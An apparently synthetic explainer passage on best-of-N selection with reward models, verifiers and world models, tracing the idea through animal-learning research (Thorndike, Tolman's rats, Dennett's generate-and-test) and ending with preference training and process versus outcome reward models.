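# Choosing among sampled candidates without trying them: reward models, verifiers and world models as selectors

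## What does it mean to choose without trying?

Choosing without trying means using a learned evaluator to rate several candidate answers, programs or plans for the same task, and keeping the top-rated one before running any of them. Suppose a coding agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, with tools) has written eight programs for the same machine-learning problem, and each needs nine hours to train its model and report a score. Running all eight in turn takes three days, and seven of the results are discarded. An evaluator can instead read the eight programs and predict which will score best, so that the agent runs only that one.

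These numbers are realistic. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report runs of up to nine hours on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks. Their own agent drafts ten programs at a time, has a language model compare them in pairs, and runs only the winner. They estimate that a run takes hours and a judgement takes seconds.

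The *generator* is the model or process that produces the *candidates*, here the eight programs. *Execution*, or trying, means running all or part of a candidate to get new evidence about it from the world. The *true outcome* is how well the candidate would do by the standard that matters, here its score on test data that the agent never sees. A *selector* is any rule that picks one candidate using only the task and the candidates, without running any of them. Most selectors give each candidate a number, the *proxy score*, that stands in for the true outcome.

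Running a program does not always reveal its true outcome. The agent usually gets a validation score, computed on data it set aside, and Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the better validation score does not always do better on the final test.

The standard way to put a selector to work is *best-of-N*:

1. Draw N candidates from the generator for the same task.
2. Give each candidate a proxy score.
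3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this the most common strategy of its kind. The strategy doesn't change the generator, so it appeals to anyone for whom retraining is too expensive, as *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) also points out.

### Where the proxy score comes from

Some selectors, such as taking a majority vote over final answers or taking the first answer, use no trained scorer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compares both with the generator's stated confidence, a reward model and a prompted language model on the same candidates. Such rules need little computation and are useful mainly as baselines that a learned selector should beat.

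A *reward model* is a model trained on preferences or recorded outcomes to score candidates. The preferences usually come from people who compared pairs of answers. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, trained a selector on recorded outcomes, using pairs of programs labelled with the one that had scored better when both ran.

A *learned verifier* estimates whether a candidate is correct, which suits tasks with a right answer, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a software bug. Engineers also call a test suite a verifier, but a learned verifier judges a candidate without running it. Some verifiers rate each candidate separately, and others compare candidates with each other. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), comparison takes more calls to the verifier, but separate rating requires scores that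 mean the same thing from one candidate to the next.

A *judge* is a general language model prompted to score or compare candidates, with no special training to do so. In one baseline from *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), the agent samples three possible actions at every step, a judge compares them using the task and the history so far, and the agent takes only the selected action.

A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state or an action. It suits choices whose reward comes late, such as a move in a game. Q-learning, an early method of this kind, learns action values without a model of the environment. Lee and colleagues apply this idea to choosing among programs.

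A *world model* predicts what would happen if an agent took an action or followed a plan. An evaluator must then score these predictions before the agent can choose. WebDreamer, the web-browsing agent in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), uses a language model for both roles. For each candidate action, the language model describes how the page would change, proposes a next action, and continues for a set number of steps. It then scores each imagined sequence, and the agent executes the first action of the highest-scoring one. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to research by using a language model to predict the results of proposed experiments from the records of earlier real ones.

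### The line between judging and trying

Running a unit test counts as trying a candidate, even though the system does it before committing to an answer, because the test runs the candidate's code and the result is new evidence.

For Lee and colleagues, a selector chooses without trying when its prediction is independent of the execution result, given the task and the candidates. A bigger model or a longer chain of reasoning does not break this condition, since both work on the same inputs. Training a candidate on a small subsample of the data or querying the environment does break it. Lee and colleagues count both as executions, so a partial trial counts even if it takes a hundredth of the compute of a full run.

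Research on software agents makes much the same distinction. *SWE-RM* (2025) and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) both divide patch verifiers into execution-based ones, mostly unit tests, and execution-free ones, in which a model scores the patch without running the repository. The latter paper describes the trade-off between them. Tests reflect how the code behaves in its real setting, but each task may need its own sandbox and the tests may fail to separate good patches from bad. Execution-free scoring is lightweight but can be less reliable, partly because it sometimes responds to a patch's style instead of its function.

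A trial can follow a judgement within seconds. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent writes down whether it expects a check (a test or reproduction script) to pass, then runs it. The forecast is a judgement, and the run is a trial.

Two kinds of procedure are borderline cases. Zheng and colleagues run a script that profiles the dataset, and they give their judge a written report of its output before the judge compares programs. No candidate has run, so the choice is still made without trying. The verifier in *Dockerless* (2026) explores a software repository with tool calls before it gives its verdict on a patch. Opening a file only gives the verifier more information about the task, but a tool call that ran the patched code would be a trial. The useful test is whether the returned information depends on what the candidate did when it ran.

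Many working systems both try candidates and use a model to choose among them. For the high-compute coding scores in its *Claude 4* announcement of May 2025, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the repository's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick among the rest. Because running the tests is a trial, results from such a pipeline are weak evidence of how well the scoring model would choose by itself.

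### Having a good candidate and picking it

On tasks with a right answer, best-of-N can fail in two places. The generator may never produce a correct candidate, or the selector may pass one over. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(some candidate is correct) × P(a correct one is selected, given that there is one)

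The first factor is *coverage*, which depends on the generator and on N, not on the selector. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) points out that the product is exact as long as the selector must return one of the candidates. A system that merges several candidates into a new answer could be right even when every candidate is wrong.

Results from Qwen3-Next, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, show why it is useful to separate coverage from selection. The model wrote three solutions to each of 60 competition mathematics problems, then picked one of the three to submit. At least one solution was correct for 38 problems, and the model submitted a correct one for 30. Coverage was therefore 38/60, the selection rate was 30/38, and success was 30/60. With a single attempt at each problem, the model had solved 31. Sampling three solutions produced a correct one for seven more problems than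 that, but the model picked a wrong solution for eight of the 38, so it solved one fewer problem overall.

The balance between the two factors varies widely by task. On questions about data tables, *GRACE* (2026) reports a correct candidate in 77.6% of pools and a correct pick in 86.3% of those, for an overall success rate of 66.9%. Most candidates were already correct, so a random pick would have scored 62.9%, only 4 points lower. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) tests whether a model can predict the position a particular person had taken. A prompt that drew out varied answers raised coverage to 73.2%, but the model picked the right answer in only 34.8% of the covered cases, where a blind choice among four distinct answers would get 25%. The overall success rate was therefore about 25%.

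Coverage is also the highest accuracy any selector can achieve. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a perfect verifier choosing among 32 answers to school mathematics problems reached an accuracy of 0.772, the same as coverage. When the experimenters flipped its verdicts at random half the time, accuracy fell to 0.211, about the same as with no selection.

A selector can make a difference only when the pool contains both right and wrong answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) leaves all other pools out of its comparison because every selector scores the same on them. Mixed pools can be a small minority. In the programming part of the study by Yang and colleagues, they made up 98 of 500 scheduled cases.

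The second factor also includes failures unrelated to judgement. With GLM-5, another of their models, the pool contained a correct program for 88 of 100 programming tasks, but the system submitted a correct one for 55. In 27 of the 33 missed cases, the selection step returned no valid choice.

### Accuracy, value and regret

Many tasks have better and worse answers but no single right one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four candidates whose true outcomes are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection gets 0.90. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the system has to pick one at random and gets about 0.74 on average. Even if the judge is right that all four are good answers, the system gains nothing from drawing four instead of one.

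Landesberg calls the share of the available gain that a selector captures its *recovery*. It is the selector's average minus the random average, divided by a perfect selector's average minus the random average. The judge that ties everything has a recovery of zero. A selector that always kept the second-best of these four candidates would have a negative recovery. It would get 0.70, which is less than a random pick gets on average, because the best candidate is far better than the other three.

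Lee and colleagues define three further quantities for a selector:

- *Accuracy* is the probability that it picks the candidate that would win if all of them ran.
- *Value* is the expected true outcome of the candidate it picks.
- *Regret* is the highest value that any selector could reach from the same inputs, minus this selector's value.

High accuracy does not guarantee high value. In one example, one program always scores 0.6, and the other scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second program beats the first 51% of the time, but its expected score is only 0.51 × 0.61, or about 0.31.

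| Program the selector keeps | Accuracy | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always scores 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Scores 0.61 or 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

A selector trained only to predict winners should keep the second program, and it would give up almost half the achievable score for two points of accuracy. This matters in practice because training data often records only which candidate won, not by how much.

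Regret and recovery also measure a selector against different standards. Regret uses the best choice anyone could make before the run, while recovery uses the candidate that really was best. In this example, someone who could see both results would take the 0.61 whenever it came up and average 0.605, so even the selector with zero regret falls slightly short of full recovery.

### Reasons to skip the trial

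The most obvious reason to choose without trying is to save compute, but whether it does depends on the task. Yang and colleagues note that one judgement by a language model can take as much compute as generating another answer. Running a short program that comes with example inputs may well take less compute than asking a model about it, whereas a nine-hour training run takes more.

Delay is a separate problem. With eight machines, the agent in the opening case could run all its programs at once and have every score in nine hours. But such agents improve a program step by step, and if each new draft has to wait for the previous result, extra machines can't run the drafts at the same time.

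An agent that works in someone's email or bank account changes the account with every attempt, and some of those changes cannot be undone, so it cannot try four plans and keep the best. In Yang and colleagues' agent tasks, the model therefore drafted several plans and executed only the one it picked. *WebSynthesis* (2025) gives avoiding irreversible errors as one reason web agents simulate an action before taking it. Executing only one plan makes the selector harder to check, because nobody learns whether a rejected plan would have been better, and Yang and colleagues leave coverage undefined for these tasks.

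There may also be no automatic check. *Best-of-Evidence* observes that scoring whole answers is natural in code and arithmetic but less so in many tasks that involve images, where a check may confirm one detail of an answer and leave the rest unverified. For advice or an essay, the true outcome is how a reader would judge it. A developer can ask readers to judge a sample of answers and train a reward model on their judgments, but cannot ask them about every candidate answer.

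## Where does the idea come from in the study of learning?

The scientific study of learning began with animals that tried actions rather than judging them in advance. Around 1900, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike put cats and dogs in puzzle boxes, cages that opened when the animal made the right movement. The animals escaped by trial and error and got faster with practice. Thorndike summed up the pattern in his *law of effect*: an animal tends to repeat actions that brought it something good and to drop actions that did not. Selection therefore happens only after the animal has carried out every candidate action, and it depends on the consequences.

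The law appealed to psychologists partly because it requires no intelligence in the learner. In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) compares it with natural selection. An animal starts with a large and fairly random stock of links between situations and responses. Reward makes some of these links more likely to recur, and the rest die out. B. F. Skinner, the best-known of the behaviourists (psychologists who tried to explain behaviour without referring to thoughts), also connected the two processes. He wrote in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that learning from consequences evolved through natural selection but works on a very different time scale.

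An animal that learns only in this way has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Some mistakes are fatal, and animals and people avoid many of those without having made them. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) gives the example of a baby that has just learned to crawl. It refuses to cross a pane of glass over a drop, even when its mother calls from the other side, though it has never fallen.

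Inheritance can explain the baby's refusal, since ancestors who crawled over edges left fewer descendants, but it is a poor explanation when the problem is new to the whole species. *Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995) describes how the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler set chimpanzees such problems on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920. Köhler hung a banana out of reach and left boxes nearby, or put the banana outside the cage and a stick inside. Almost all the animals learned to climb on a box, and one stacked four. Only two worked out how to join two rods into a longer one. The chimpanzees often stopped for a while and then carried out the whole solution in one go. Köhler also put chickens behind a barrier, and they got around it only when their frantic running happened to take them to a spot where they could see the way.

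Köhler called what happened during the pause "insight", a sudden new way of seeing the situation. Cziko objects that this names the event without explaining it. Köhler had asked why a person stuck on a geometry problem thinks of drawing the one line that solves it, before knowing that it will. Cziko answers that the brain produces one way of seeing the figure after another until it recognizes one that works. On this view, trial and error still happens, but in the head. The pause fits that account but is weak evidence for it, because Köhler could not observe what went on in the chimpanzee's head while it sat still.

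### Rats at a fork in the maze

A rat that comes to a fork often stops and turns its head from one arm to the other before it goes on. Robert Yerkes described this behaviour early in the twentieth century, and Karl Muenzinger later named it *vicarious trial and error* (VTE), "vicarious" because the rat looks down each arm instead of walking down it. Muenzinger reported that VTE accompanied learning. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* reports that Edward Tolman found rats did more of it while they were learning to tell a black curtain from a white one, and less once they knew the task well.

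*The hippocampus and exploration* describes Tolman's three phases of learning. At first, the rat chooses at random and shows no vicarious trial and error (VTE). Then VTE becomes frequent at choice points while the rat's choices improve. Finally, the choices stop improving and VTE stops. Tolman interpreted the head movements seen in VTE as a visible sign that the rat was sampling the outcome of each option from memory.

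Later work identified more conditions under which VTE occurs. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reviews studies in which VTE appeared when the options were close in value, when the rat started from a new place, or when the experimenters changed which option was rewarded. VTE disappeared when a fixed habit, such as always turning left at a certain cue, was enough. In people, similar head turning predicted better performance.

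These findings are consistent with a rat weighing its options, but also with simpler explanations. In the curtain task both curtains are in plain view, so a rat that looks at each in turn is collecting visual information, which doesn't require thinking about consequences. A rat with two competing habits might also turn its head back and forth. This conflict would produce Tolman's three phases, because the rat would have no habits at the start, two of similar strength in the middle, and one dominant habit at the end. A link between VTE and learning therefore can't show which explanation is right, because VTE would accompany learning under all of them.

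Experimenters have also damaged the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and for finding one's way, to see whether VTE depends on it. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* reports that in 1995 Hu and Amsel found less VTE in rats with this damage on a visual discrimination task, particularly early in learning. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett and colleagues did not find this effect on a visual task, but they did find an effect on a spatial one. Intact rats showed more VTE before they had located the reward than afterwards, while rats with hippocampal damage showed about the same amount at both stages. So the hippocampus seems to matter for VTE when the rat has to remember places, but may not when it only has to compare things it can see. Neither result shows that VTE improves the choice, since the damage could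 harm memory and reduce VTE separately.

### With a map or without one

If Tolman was right, a rat at a fork knows something about what lies at the end of each arm. He later called this kind of knowledge a cognitive map. Clark Hull, the leading behaviourist theorist, proposed the *anticipatory goal response* as an account that needs no map.

A rat that finds food at the end of a maze chews and salivates there. Through ordinary conditioning, small parts of that response begin to occur earlier, when the rat meets cues that have regularly come before the food. These partial responses produce sensations, which become linked to the movements that lead to the food. At a fork, when the rat turns toward the arm that used to lead to food, the cues there set off a stronger anticipatory response than the cues on the other side, so the rat is more likely to go that way. It chooses without walking down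 either arm or representing what is at the end. It relies only on the stronger pull toward one side, which works much like a proxy score.

The two accounts make different predictions when a rat learns its way around a maze before the maze contains anything it wants. Tolman and Charles Honzik published the classic experiment on such *latent learning* in 1930. Hungry rats went through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. For the first ten days, the third group made many more errors than the group that always found food. The day after its first meal in the maze, it made about as few errors as that group.

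One meal could hardly have taught the rats the correct turn at 14 forks. They must have learned the layout during the days without food in the maze, and begun to use it once they had a reason to. This is a problem for the original law of effect, which says that animals learn through reward. It is also a problem for Hull's theory, because a rat that has never eaten in the maze has no goal response to anticipate there. A defender of Hull can reply that a single meal ties the response to cues at the end of the maze, and that similar cues elsewhere then trigger it. That would explain a quick improvement, but it less easily explains improvement at forks far from the food.

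Behaviourists also replied that animals have a curiosity drive, which makes exploring an empty maze rewarding in itself. Dennett considers this reply vacuous because it means that any environment with something to learn supplies its own reward, so no experiment of this type could count against the law. He adds that the idea of curiosity is sound enough in other contexts, since any powerful learner needs something like it.

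Latent learning shows that knowing what leads where is separate from knowing what is worth having, and that an animal can acquire the two at different times. It doesn't show that the rats imagined the route at each fork, because they could have used what they had learned in some other way.

### Selectors that stand in for the world

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who had studied with Tolman, combined trying and judging in one process, which he called blind variation and selective retention. One part of the process produces variants without foreknowledge of which will succeed, and another part keeps the ones that do. Blind variants need not be random. A person working on a geometry problem draws on everything they know about geometry, but their attempts are still blind in Cziko's sense, because if they could tell beforehand which attempt would succeed, they would have no problem to solve.

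Campbell used the term *vicarious selector* for a process that selects in place of a slower or more dangerous one. Richerson and Boyd, quoted by Callebaut and Riedl (1997) in *Evolution and Cognition*, explain that natural selection has shaped the sensations of reward and punishment so that learning normally favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce. For example, pain after a burn helps eliminate behaviour that death would otherwise eliminate. Campbell arranged such processes in a nested hierarchy that also includes perception and scientific enquiry.

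In the first substitution, pain stands in for death, but the animal still has to touch the fire to feel the pain. In the second, a memory or a percept stands in for the pain, so the animal can avoid the fire without a trial. Similarly, a blind person with a stick and a sighted person can both avoid a ditch, but the blind person has to reach for it, while the sighted person only has to look.

According to Campbell, a selector's knowledge comes only from earlier selection. Taste can steer an animal toward sugar because, over many generations, animals that liked sweet things were better fed. The preference preserves the results of those trials, and it works as long as sweet things supply energy. It fails with artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet but supply almost no energy, because taste can't detect the difference.

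Campbell did not claim that a selection process makes its results true. Heyes and Frankel, who edited his last paper for the same journal issue, report that he thought selection could produce religious as well as scientific beliefs. He also pointed to selection within science that works against accuracy, chiefly the processes that keep science going as a social system. A belief may therefore last because it holds a group together. By the same reasoning, a selector's survival through a long history of testing shows only that it did well enough by whatever standard was used to test it.

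### Dennett's inner environment

Dennett gave the most explicit argument that something like this has to exist. His essay *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975) opens with a remark by the poet Paul Valéry that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and one to choose among them. Dennett asks whether this is just a plausible observation or something that any adequate psychology must accept, and he argues for the latter. The argument runs as follows:

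1. Economists take it for granted that people know roughly what they want and act accordingly. Psychologists have to explain how there come to be creatures of which this is true. Their explanation must not rest on further intelligence, such as a clever creator or a clever little person inside the head.
2. Natural selection is a model of the kind of explanation required. It gets well-designed bodies out of undesigned variation and mechanical sorting. The law of effect does the same for behaviour.
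3. In its original form, however, the law of effect covers only actions that the animal has performed. People and monkeys seem to think out some actions and select them beforehand.
4. Suppose that some animals start life with an *inner environment*, a region of the brain that reacts to possible actions and makes them more or less likely. In some of these animals it favours harmful actions, in others it makes no difference, and in a lucky few it mostly favours useful ones.
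5. The lucky few learn faster and more safely than animals that have to act in order to learn, so they leave more descendants.

The argument accounts for animals that select actions before performing them, and it doesn't assume intelligence at any step. Animals inherit their inner environment, but Dennett expects that in more versatile creatures experience changes it, so that they learn how to learn.

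He also states a condition the arrangement must meet to work. An inner environment sorts mechanically, so it can respond only to physical features of what happens in the brain. Those features must regularly go together with what the potential action would do, or sorting by them would be no better than chance. A proxy score must be related to the true outcome in the same way, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a given selector meets this requirement well. Evolution favours a selector that beats the available alternatives in the places where the animals live.

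Dennett found support in artificial intelligence. Many programs of the time used a method called generate-and-test, in which one part proposes solutions and another accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already learned such criteria from play. Dennett identified the tester with his inner environment, and he took the success of these programs as evidence that inner selection can work without hidden intelligence. A programmer may describe the parts as if they understood things, but each must eventually break down into steps simple enough for a machine to carry out.

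He then made a stronger claim, that *every* process of genuine learning must use generate-and-test. A system that learns ends up with a design it did not have before, and the information that distinguishes the new design must come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the programmer did the designing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the designing took place earlier. In all other cases, chance or an unplanned input contributes to the new design. Such contributions can improve the design more often than luck would only if the old design can use information it already has to reject the bad ones.

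Dennett's argument is weakest in the step from "must be able to reject" to "must generate and test". A program that produces several solutions and compares them can naturally be said to test them, but a dog that learns to expect food because a bell rings before each meal does not obviously produce any candidates. It picks up a regularity in what it perceives. If Dennett counts this as the dog's brain selecting from the stimulation that reaches it, then "selection" covers any system that responds to some inputs and ignores others, and his claim loses most of its content.

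Dennett thinks the division of labour between producer and chooser depends on the pair, whereas Valéry gave most of the credit to the chooser. Some producers seldom offer a poor suggestion, which leaves their choosers little to do, and others are so erratic that everything depends on a severe editor. Dennett also cites the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's point that generate-and-test is inefficient unless the generator already favours likely solutions. That selectivity needs an explanation, which for Dennett is always an earlier round of generating and testing, in the individual or in its ancestors.

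### When is a filter a forecast?

Two decades later Dennett turned the argument into a tower, with a different kind of creature on each floor. *Darwinian creatures* have a fixed design, and selection acts on them through survival and death. *Skinnerian creatures* try out actions and repeat the ones that bring reward. *Popperian creatures* reject some possible actions before trying them. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". *Gregorian creatures*, on a higher floor, also think with tools they get from others, above all language.

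A Popperian creature needs a filter, and Dennett insists that the filter must contain information about the outside world. Ruling out actions by flipping a coin would be no better than acting blindly. The information need not be a small copy of the world. A flight simulator reproduces the cockpit in detail so that pilots can make their errors safely. A book that explains what to do in each emergency would serve the same purpose, though less well.

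In Dennett's account, the filter can be very simple. He suggests that the body often supplies it, when the thought of an action brings on nausea, dizziness or fear and the animal holds back. One of his examples is the baby at the edge of the glass. Another is a rat that eats a new food, receives an injection that makes it vomit, and then avoids anything that looks or smells like that food. In both examples the filter is wrong, because the glass was safe and the food was harmless. Because such simple filters qualify, Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates as Popperian.

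Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks that this undermines the scheme. If any use of experience to screen actions is enough for the third floor, then so is classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food at the sound of a bell. It appears in nearly every major group of animals with a left and a right side, including a worm with 302 neurons, yet it involves no trial, outward or inward. Godfrey-Smith argues that the third floor is a version of generate-and-test only if something inside the animal assesses what an action would lead to, rather than merely blocking some actions.

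The objection holds for Dennett's own examples. The rat avoids the food because its smell has become unpleasant, and its behaviour doesn't require it to predict that eating will make it vomit. The baby's fear can stop it even if it doesn't expect to fall. A selector of this type accepts or rejects a candidate based on what the candidate resembles. The same distinction separates the reward models in the previous section, which can score a plan without predicting its results, from the world models, which have to predict them first. Still, the objection is more about how to classify these selectors than about whether they are useful. A filter that only reacts to resemblance does spare the animal a dangerous trial, and it may be much easier to build.

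Godfrey-Smith thinks full assessment of consequences is probably rare. People can do it, and he thinks some mammals and birds may be able to. He suspects that it depends on causal reasoning. In his example, an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. By association, it can learn to expect fruit when the wind blows. If it happens to shake the branch itself, it can learn from the reward to do so again. An animal that understands causes could shake the branch after only watching the wind do it. Taylor and colleagues built a puzzle box on this principle for New Caledonian crows, which are known for using tools. Two-year-old children went straight from watching to acting and the crows did not, although the crows did learn to repeat actions that had brought them food.

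Godfrey-Smith also doubts that the floors above the Skinnerian one form a tower. The lower part looks like one, since on present evidence every animal that learns from the consequences of its actions can also learn by association. Above that, he sees several abilities that may have evolved separately, including abstraction, causal reasoning, imitation and mapping. Bees can find their way home after experimenters disrupt their simpler methods of navigation, and they can learn to choose the larger of two objects, but there is no sign that they reason about causes. Octopuses return to their dens by routes they did not take on the way out. An animal with a good map might be able to compare routes in advance, but not other kinds of action.

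He also makes a historical point against Dennett. If the animals that learn by association came first, then the earliest learning within a lifetime worked by tracking regularities, not by generate-and-test, even though natural selection produced it. This is direct evidence against the claim that all learning must select among variants, but it depends on a family tree with many gaps. Researchers have not tested most species, and failed experiments often go unpublished.

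### Brain activity that runs ahead of the rat

Rats are good subjects for testing whether an animal really assesses consequences, because they have maps and experimenters can record their brain activity during vicarious trial and error (VTE). The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. By recording many of these cells together, an experimenter can work out where the rat is from their firing alone.

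Johnson and Redish recorded such groups of cells while rats ran a maze made of several T-junctions. At the junction where an error had the worst consequences, the firing sometimes stopped matching the rat's position. Cells for places further along one arm fired in sequence, as if the rat were moving down it, and then cells for the other arm did the same. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* reports that these sweeps happened while the rat was showing VTE. The sweeps are far better evidence for Tolman's interpretation than counts of head turns were, because seeing or smelling the entrance to an arm could not by itself explain why cells for its far end fired in order.

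In a later review of the field, Redish argued that animals mentally assess their options during vicarious trial and error (VTE). *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* makes a weaker claim, that the behaviour may be related to deliberation without being the same thing.

The caution is justified, because the sweeps are evidence only about how candidates are produced. Place cells represent places, so a sequence that runs down the left arm and then the right corresponds to producing two candidates. To choose between them, the rat would also need some estimate of what each is worth, and the experiment could not read one from the sweep. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* names the ventral striatum among the structures implicated in VTE. This area is involved in reward, so it would be a natural place for the estimate.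 But simultaneous activity in the place cells and the ventral striatum does not yet prove that the ventral striatum rates the candidates the place cells produce.

A different maze experiment makes the gap clearer. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports recordings from six rats on a maze with four routes, two of which led to the same goal. The pattern of firing before the routes divided showed which way the rat was about to go. But the patterns for the two routes with the shared goal were no more alike than expected by chance. If the cells had been signalling the goal or its value, those patterns should have been similar, so the cells seem to have signalled the path instead.

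Other recordings showed signs of the coming choice even earlier. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* followed rats that had to go to the correct one of three sand-filled wells. On average, 64% of the cells active while the rat was still in the start box represented paths it would take on the way out. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* used firing in both areas to predict whether a rat would turn left or right. The predictions were better than chance at every point of the run, including the stretch before the fork, and those from the hippocampus became more accurate over the sessions.

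These results may mean that the rat is considering a route, or that it has already picked one and is holding it in mind. If the signal grows more accurate as the rat masters the task, the second explanation fits at least as well, because vicarious trial and error fades over the same period. To show that the brain compares options, an experiment would need to find neural activity for both options, a value assigned to each, and a choice that changes when the experimenter alters those values.

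Engineers have also built the mechanism to test whether it behaves as rats do. The robot in *An Improved Dyna-Q Algorithm Inspired by the Forward Prediction Mechanism* uses a version of Dyna, Richard Sutton's method of learning partly from experience that a model simulates. Before it moves, the robot sweeps ahead along possible paths. These sweeps grew shorter as its choices became more certain during training, and longer again when the experimenters moved the goal. VTE in rats rises and falls in the same way. The robot's designers, though, built it to attach a learned value to each imagined path.

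## How does a trained scorer choose among completions?

The recordings from rats showed possible paths but not the value of each one. In a language-model system, a separate scorer assigns the values, and engineers can train and inspect it. This scorer, a reward model or learned verifier, rates each *completion*, a language model's full answer. It is trained on either preferences or records of whether answers were correct.

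### Training on preferences

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade answers on a consistent scale. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

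Training makes the recorded choices more probable by reducing a loss:

loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and a person preferred A. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% probability that A is preferred, and the loss is 0.37. Training then pushes A's score up and B's score down, each in proportion to the remaining 31%. If the person had preferred B, the loss would be 1.17, and training would push the scores in the opposite directions more than twice as strongly. Once the preferred completion's score is higher by 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is only 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training.

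Adding 10 to both scores in a comparison would not change the loss, which uses only their difference. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the comparisons leave an unknown constant in the learned reward, which can vary from one task to the next. An answer that scores 3 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. This is a problem for a system that accepts any answer above a fixed score, but not for best-of-N, which compares answers to the same task.

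The preferences can also come from another language model. That is cheaper, but the reward model then learns the other model's mistakes along with its good judgements.

### Training on recorded correctness

For tasks with a checkable answer, the label can be whether the candidate was right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early and influential verifier of this kind at OpenAI. They wrote a dataset called GSM8K, with 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and used 7,500 of them for training. Their procedure was:

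1. Fine-tune a language model on the worked solutions to make the generator.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by its final answer.
3. Train a second model to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
4. For a new problem, apply best-of-N to 100 solutions, with the predicted chance of being correct as the proxy score.

The generator's training stopped after two passes through the data. With more training, its single best guess kept improving, but its 100 samples became too similar and coverage fell.

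A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Adding the verifier improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With few training problems, the verifier did not help at all. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the verifier memorizing the right answers before learning to recognize sound reasoning.

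The labels are flawed because a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

### Scoring the answer or every step

An *outcome reward model* is a verifier trained on final answers. *V-STaR* (2024) uses this name for the design by Cobbe and colleagues. The labels show that a solution is wrong but not where the error is. A *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps instead.

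*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly chose wrong solutions that the current scorer had rated highly, because labels on obvious mistakes would have improved it little.

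The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The outcome scorer did only slightly better than a majority vote over final answers, and the step scorer's lead grew with the number of candidates. The two scorers had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small step and outcome scorers on identical solutions, with labels from their large step scorer. The small scorers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

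On questions from recent exams, with 100 candidates for each, the step scorer got 72.9% right, the outcome scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome scorer beat voting only on the American Mathematics Competitions problems, by 49.1% to 32.8%, and did worse than voting in calculus, chemistry and physics.

To choose between whole solutions, a step scorer has to reduce its step scores to one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, as does *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025). The product estimates the probability that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues also considered taking the minimum, which rates a solution by its weakest step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score, which makes sense if that score reflects all the earlier steps.

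The choice can change the winner. Consider a long solution with six steps scored 0.9 each, and a short one with steps scored 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95:

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Short | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The product favours the short solution although its middle step looks doubtful, because every extra step lowers the product a little.

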